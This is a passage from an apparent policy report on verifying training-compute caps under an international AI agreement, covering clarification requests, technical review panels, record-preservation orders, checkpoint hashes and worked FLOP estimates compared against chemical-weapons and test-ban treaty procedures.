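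The chips would be affordable. At the $30,000 per H100 that Baker and colleagues use, 1,000 of them cost $30 million, although buildings, networking and security would add to that. With a record of 10,000 segments, the tests that need little compute and the 44 re-runs would together take about 24 days on 1,000 chips. A cluster of 10,000 chips could finish in about two and a half days, inside the chemical convention's ten-day limit. Agreeing on who supplies the chips would probably be harder than paying for them, because Chinese and American officials might not trust each other's hardware. The cluster also needs hardware that can reproduce the original run, and a developer may have trained on chips of its own design that nobody else can buy.

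Choi and colleagues suggest a way around that last problem. The checker asks the developer to repeat a chosen segment on its own cluster, saving checkpoints much closer together. The checker then applies the tests to these smaller pieces, and repeats this until the pieces are small enough to re-run with little compute. In the worked example, the developer's 100,000 chips could repeat 44 of 1,000 segments in less than a day. If the developer saved 100 checkpoints within each, 1,000 H100s could re-run one piece in about 20 minutes, compared with 34 hours for the whole segment. The developer would make the new checkpoints after the accusation, but each repeated segment would have to begin and end at weights whose hashes it had deposited during the original run.

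## From the answer to a decision

An accused developer may answer with a counting correction, a list of better methods, a teacher model and a training record, and the council has to reach one decision from all of them. No treaty has a procedure for doing this in training compute cases. The procedure below is a suggestion, except where it borrows rules from a named treaty or law.

### What the request has to disclose

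A developer can't correct an estimate without knowing how the analysts made it. Suppose they inferred the compute from benchmark scores, and the developer replies with its number of active parameters. The reply may be true, but it corrects an assumption the analysts never made. A request should therefore give:

- the model, with its release date and, if the weights are public, a hash of the file;
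- the method, the reference models, and the compute figure the analysts used for each;
- the central estimate, the error range, and the known models on which the analysts measured that range;
- the main assumptions, including counting rules, token count, active share of parameters and any correction for the age of the reference models;
- the provision of the agreement that the developer may have broken.

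The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX* lists the minimum an inspection request must contain. The convention has no such list for clarification requests, so a state can ask a vague question and then call the answer inadequate.

The requesting state may have good reasons for secrecy. Chalmers and Wingo point out that a state may refuse to share evidence from satellites or other intelligence because doing so would reveal how it collects that evidence, and that other governments may not understand or trust what it does share. The analysts may also have calibrated their estimate on a competitor's confidential figures, or may want to keep their test questions secret because a developer that had the questions could train its next model to fail them.

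A workable rule would let a state withhold evidence, but not rely on the evidence it withholds. Suppose satellite images allowed the analysts in the worked example to narrow their error range from a factor of 5 to a factor of 3. If their government won't share the images, its request should use the factor of 5. The range would then be 8×10^25 to 2×10^27 FLOP, which includes the cap of 10^26 but is still above the declared 6×10^25. The state could also show the images to neutral experts in confidence and ask them to confirm the narrower range, much as the EU lets named outsiders read a full case file.

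### What the answer has to contain

In its answer, the developer should list the assumptions it disputes and, for each, give the factor by which its correction lowers the estimate, the uncertainty in that factor, and the supporting evidence. It should also include the full calculation behind the declared figure, phase by phase, and an inventory of the surviving records. The requesting state could receive a short version while the reviewers get the details in confidence.

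Some answers will have gaps because the developer is protecting its methods. The convention's inspection rules handle this well by requiring a state that gives inspectors less than full access to make "every reasonable effort to provide alternative means" of clearing up the concern. If the same rule applied to answers, a developer could keep its optimizer secret from a rival government as long as it let a neutral panel test the optimizer.

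A false answer should be a violation in itself, as it already is for AI companies under EU rules. Proving that an answer was false will often be easier than proving that a training run exceeded the cap. Someone who finds a deleted log can show that the developer lied, even if they don't know exactly how much compute the developer used.

### Who reviews it

Under Article IX the requesting state decides whether an answer is good enough. An AI agreement could instead send every answer directly to a standing technical panel, which would report to the council. Baker and colleagues note that studies of arms control have found permanent consultative commissions helpful with ambiguous evidence. A standing panel can also practise. *Lessons Learned from the First U.S./Russian Federation Joint Tabletop Exercise* describes how American and Russian specialists spent six days in Snezhinsk, Russia, in October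 1998 rehearsing a test-ban inspection on paper. Each side had its own sample consultation and clarification package. Members of an AI agreement could rehearse with models whose training compute they already know, and see how often the panel reaches the right answer.

Choosing the panel is harder. The Chemical Weapons Convention bars nationals of both the requesting and the inspected state from an inspection team. In a dispute between the United States and China, that rule would exclude most of the people who have trained a very large model. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues requires both sides to approve the inspectors, which would allow American and Chinese experts to serve but give each side a veto. An agreement could limit the veto by having both sides approve a long list of experts before any dispute and drawing the panel from it by lot.

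Commercial ties matter as much as nationality. The European Commission considers an expert's contracts with the company over the previous 12 months and lets the company object to an appointment. Outside experts who read the file on the company's behalf must tell the Commission if they go to work for that company, or for another in the same markets, within three years after the investigation ends. A compute panel would need rules at least this strict.

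The panel would report its findings, and the council would decide what to do. The report could fit in a few lines, giving a combined correction factor, its error range and a list of the failed checks. Baker and colleagues observe that a yes-or-no result leaks almost nothing, while a few kilobytes could be enough to reveal an algorithm or some training data.

### Ten days for documents, sixty for tests

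A few checks fit within the chemical convention's ten-day limit. The times in the table assume that the experts, files and chips are ready and that each H100 runs at 50% of peak.

| Check | Estimated time | Fits in 10 days? |
|---|---|---|
| Redo the analysts' arithmetic with the developer's numbers | A day or two | Yes |
| Rank candidate teachers statistically | A few days | Yes |
| Score the model before and after distillation | A few days | Yes |
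| Repeat a distillation stage of 10^23 FLOP | 2.3 days on 1,000 H100s | Barely |
| Test ten named methods in small runs | 8 days on 1,000 H100s, plus preparation | No |
| Test the methods together at 10^24 FLOP | 23 days on 2,000 H100s | No |
| Check a deposited training record | 24 days on 1,000 H100s, or 2.5 days on 10,000 | Only with a large cluster ready |
| Search another company's logs | Weeks or longer | No |
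| Train 100 comparison models at 10^23 FLOP each | 234 days on 1,000 H100s | No |

Ranking the teachers is quick. Rawat and colleagues needed only about 200 questions in each of two sets, so four candidate teachers would mean generating and scoring roughly 1,600 answers. Full-size comparison models like those Chen and Du use are far too slow.

The ten-day limit should therefore apply to the documents. The chemical convention lets a state take an unresolved doubt to all members 60 days after writing to the council, and the same period here would leave 50 days for tests. If the panel needed ten of those days to prepare, then with 4,000 H100s it could run the small tests, the larger tests and the record check at the same time and finish by about day 44, leaving two weeks to write its report. The chips would cost about $120 million at $30,000 each, which the members could spread over many disputes.

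Scher and colleagues propose a much faster process. Under their draft, the council learns of a concern at the same time as the accused state, which then has five days to explain. They chose five days because digital developments spread quickly, and they say even that may be too long. They also hope that a quick procedure will persuade states to wait for a ruling before taking "protective actions", which in the draft include cyberattacks and military strikes on AI hardware. This is a serious argument for speed, but five days would allow only the quickest checks in the table, and an answer that nobody has had time to test is unlikely to reassure a state considering an attack.

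The panel's 60 days would also give a cheating developer with 100,000 H100s enough time to finish half of another 4×10^26 FLOP run. Baker and colleagues suggest that in extreme cases the checking side could demand that some or all of the other side's AI clusters stay off during an investigation. They warn that this could be very expensive, and one estimate with a wide error range would hardly justify a shutdown.

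### An order to keep the records

A clarification request warns a guilty developer, so the same message could order it to preserve evidence. Governments already use such orders against AI companies. In January 2026 the European Commission ordered Elon Musk's platform X to keep all internal documents and data about its chatbot Grok until the end of the year. The order was preventive, and the Commission had not yet opened an investigation into Grok (The Brussels Times, *European Commission orders X to retain all documents relating to Grok*). The order extended an earlier one about X's algorithms and illegal content (GDN Online, *EU Commission has ordered X to retain all Grok documents*). On 26 January the Commission opened a formal investigation (European Commission, *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026).

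The Chemical Weapons Convention has a physical version of this order. Within 12 hours of the inspectors' arrival in the country, the inspected state must itself start recording every vehicle that leaves the site, in logs, photographs or video. For a training run, the state could have 36 hours, the time Scher and colleagues allow for acknowledging a concern. In that time the developer would list its checkpoints, chip logs, job records and transcripts, and deposit a hash of each with the secretariat.

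The short deadline limits how much a developer can fake after the request arrives. A cluster of 100,000 H100s can repeat more than half of the declared run in ten days but less than a tenth of it in 36 hours. The deadline would not stop a developer that had prepared a false record in the months since releasing its model.

An order can't physically prevent deletion, especially if the developer's own government wants the files gone. But the inventory records what existed on the day of the request, so if a listed checkpoint later disappears, the panel can treat that check as failed. The agreement must also require developers to keep records before anyone accuses them. Baker and colleagues suggest storing sensitive data for only days if checks find no discrepancy. That could work for continuous monitoring, but a forensic finding comes after a model's release, so developers would need to keep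 training records for perhaps two years after release, under their own control if privacy law or contracts require it.

### Three explanations at once

In the worked example, the analysts estimated 4×10^26 FLOP from the model's abilities, and the developer declared 6×10^25. Suppose the developer makes three claims in its answer. First, the analysts' figures for the reference models include synthetic data generation, which the agreement does not count, making their estimate 1.5 times too high. Second, the developer's methods are twice as efficient as those used for the reference models. Third, distillation from a declared teacher accounts for a further factor of 1.3.

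The three factors multiply to 3.9 and bring the central estimate down to about 10^26 FLOP. With an error of a factor of 3 either way, the range runs from 3.4×10^25 to 3.1×10^26. The declared figure is now well within the range, but a run of three times the cap also falls inside it. If the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the chance that the true figure was at or under the cap is about 48%, so the answer has reduced a strong accusation to roughly even odds.

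Even this result requires the three factors to be independent, and they could easily overlap. If the developer saved compute by replacing synthetic data with better web text, the counting correction has already removed the compute used for synthetic data from the reference models. An efficiency test that includes that compute would credit the developer with the same saving again. If the "better data" in the efficiency claim includes the teacher's text, the developer has counted the benefit of distillation twice. A mixture-of-experts design lowers a size-based estimate because only some parameters are active, and a capability-based estimate because the design is efficient. Multiplying the two corrections would be a mistake because neither estimate contains both errors.

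The next table shows how much depends on the overlap.

| Claims that survive | Combined factor | Range after correction (FLOP) | Chance of being at or under the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1.3×10^26 to 1.2×10^27 | 2% |
| Efficiency only | 2 | 6.7×10^25 to 6×10^26 | 15% |
| Efficiency and distillation | 2.6 | 5.1×10^25 to 4.6×10^26 | 26% |
| All three | 3.9 | 3.4×10^25 to 3.1×10^26 | 48% |

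If only the efficiency claim holds up, the declared figure is outside the range again. The panel can avoid this double counting by making the corrections in a fixed order. It would recalculate the reference models' compute under the agreement's counting rules, then measure the effect of distillation by comparing the model before and after it. Finally, it would test all the other methods together, without any teacher text, under the same counting rules. Each step would account only for what the earlier steps had left unexplained.

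The corrections have their own errors, which can widen the range, but replacing a guess with a documented number can narrow it. Even if the panel accepted all three claims and cut the error to a factor of 2, the range would be 5.1×10^25 to 2.1×10^26 FLOP, which would still include both legal and illegal runs.

No correction to the estimate can clear this developer. Even if it explained the entire 6.7-fold gap, the range would run from 2×10^25 to 1.8×10^26 FLOP, with about a one in five chance that the run broke the cap. Moving the whole range below the cap would take a factor of 12, which would put the central estimate well below the figure the developer declared. To prove compliance, the developer needs direct evidence of the compute it used, such as chip-hours that an outsider can confirm or a training record that the panel can re-run.

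### Four ways a case can end

| Outcome | What the panel has found | In the worked example |
|---|---|---|
| Resolved | Direct evidence supports the declared figure | A training record deposited during the run passes its checks and adds up to 6×10^25 FLOP |
| Resolved by a corrected declaration | The declared figure was wrong, but the true figure is under the cap | The developer left out reinforcement learning, and the full total is 7.5×10^25 FLOP |
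| Partly resolved | The declared figure fits the corrected estimate, but so does a breach | The panel accepts a combined factor of 2.6 or 3.9 and has no reliable record to check |
| Unresolved | The answer is missing or unsupported, or fails its tests | The panel accepts only the efficiency factor of 2 |

If the corrected figure is over the cap, a new declaration cannot settle the case, and the council has to deal with an admitted breach. The council should be able to reopen any case if the evidence turns out to be false.

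The panel should state that "resolved" covers only the accused model, to discourage the developer from presenting the result as a general clearance.

Partly resolved cases will probably be common, so an agreement needs consequences for them short of punishment. It could require the developer to keep its records, deposit hashes throughout its next large run and accept what Baker and colleagues call a focused investigation, in which the checkers apply their usual methods more intensively to one suspect organization or facility. Baker and colleagues also suggest partial penalties, to deter a state from committing several ambiguous violations that add up to a serious one. If three runs each had a 48% chance of being legal, there would be only an 11% chance that all three were, assuming the errors were independent. But they might not be independent, because analysts who used the same method each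 time could have repeated the same mistake.

An unresolved case can lead to penalties even if the original suspicion is never proven. Chalmers and Wingo describe how the OPCW found reasonable grounds to believe that Syria had used chemical weapons in 2017. Its council then required Syria to declare its weapons and production facilities properly. When Syria submitted no new or revised declarations, the member states suspended some of its rights. A council that couldn't prove a breach of the compute cap could similarly order a developer's state to produce a full calculation, then penalize the state if it refused.

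### How either side could abuse the procedure

A government could send a clarification request mainly to learn a rival's methods. Chalmers and Wingo warn that a state could demand information nobody would reasonably give, then present the refusal as evasion. The panel should therefore be able to reject questions that aren't about the named model's compute.

Answers that are harmless individually can reveal sensitive information together. Daley points out that a series of summary reports on computing could reveal the pace of a laboratory's experiments. He wants the compliance result kept separate from everything else the checkers see, and the inspected side to be able to check what the checkers collected, kept and disclosed. An agreement could also allow only one open request per model and require new evidence for a second.

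Retaliation needs a separate limit. If a state has to open a new case for counter-requests like Russia's, that case should require its own compute estimate, with a low end above the figure the other developer declared. This would prevent a state from retaliating with only a list of insinuations.

Fining states for mistaken inspection requests would be unwise. Even well-measured estimates will contradict some honest declarations, and a state that feared a fine might not report real breaches. The council should instead penalize states that hide an assumption or understate an error range, whether or not their suspicion was correct.

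The hardest case is an innocent developer that kept no records. If it trained its model before the agreement required records, it broke no rule by not keeping them, and other evidence may still help. Suppose a cloud company's invoices show that the developer rented 100,000 H100s for 18 days, and the developer had no other chips. Even at 60% utilisation, the top of the usual range, the run could not have used more than about 9.2×10^25 FLOP, which is under the cap.

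The penalty for deleting records that the agreement requires should be severe enough that a cheater would not prefer it to the penalty for the breach the deletion hides. Some honest developers will be penalized for poor record-keeping, but the agreement can reduce their number by having the secretariat confirm, soon after each large run, that the records exist.

### Before an inspection or alongside it

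Existing law accommodates both sides of this argument. The chemical and test-ban treaties encourage states to ask questions first but preserve their right to inspect. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding*, the council's deliberations may not delay an inspection that a state has requested. Chalmers and Wingo report that Britain preferred to settle doubts quietly but said it would not wait for consultation if a concern was "serious and urgent enough". Questions can also continue after inspectors arrive. New Zealand's test-ban Act lets an official demand information to resolve an ambiguity that arises during an inspection.

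Chalmers and Wingo argue that clarification should complement inspections, and that states responding to a nuclear explosion should not have to complete a long series of procedures first. They are wary of detailed procedures because rules on what states may submit would also prevent them from finding new ways to settle a doubt. Their warning is fair, but delay destroys different evidence in a compute dispute than it does after a nuclear test. A developer can delete files in minutes, before even the fastest inspection team could arrive, but it can't easily move 100,000 chips in ten days. Ten days of warning therefore mainly gives a cheater time to invent records, and early hashes make that much harder.

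For a finding made from a released model, an agreement should therefore normally require a clarification request first and allow an inspection request from day 10, when the documents are due. A state could request an inspection sooner if it explained why, as the test-ban treaty requires. Good reasons would include a refusal to deposit hashes, signs that someone was destroying records, and evidence of another illegal run in progress. The panel would continue its tests during the inspection, so a responding state could not use the 60 days to keep inspectors out.

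Data center inspections would need different rules from chemical weapons inspections. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets the inspected state protect unrelated secrets by removing papers, covering equipment, logging off computers and turning off devices that display data. Inspectors can still take samples at a chemical plant, but most of the evidence in a data center is on the computers, so the agreement would have to specify which logs must stay open to inspectors.
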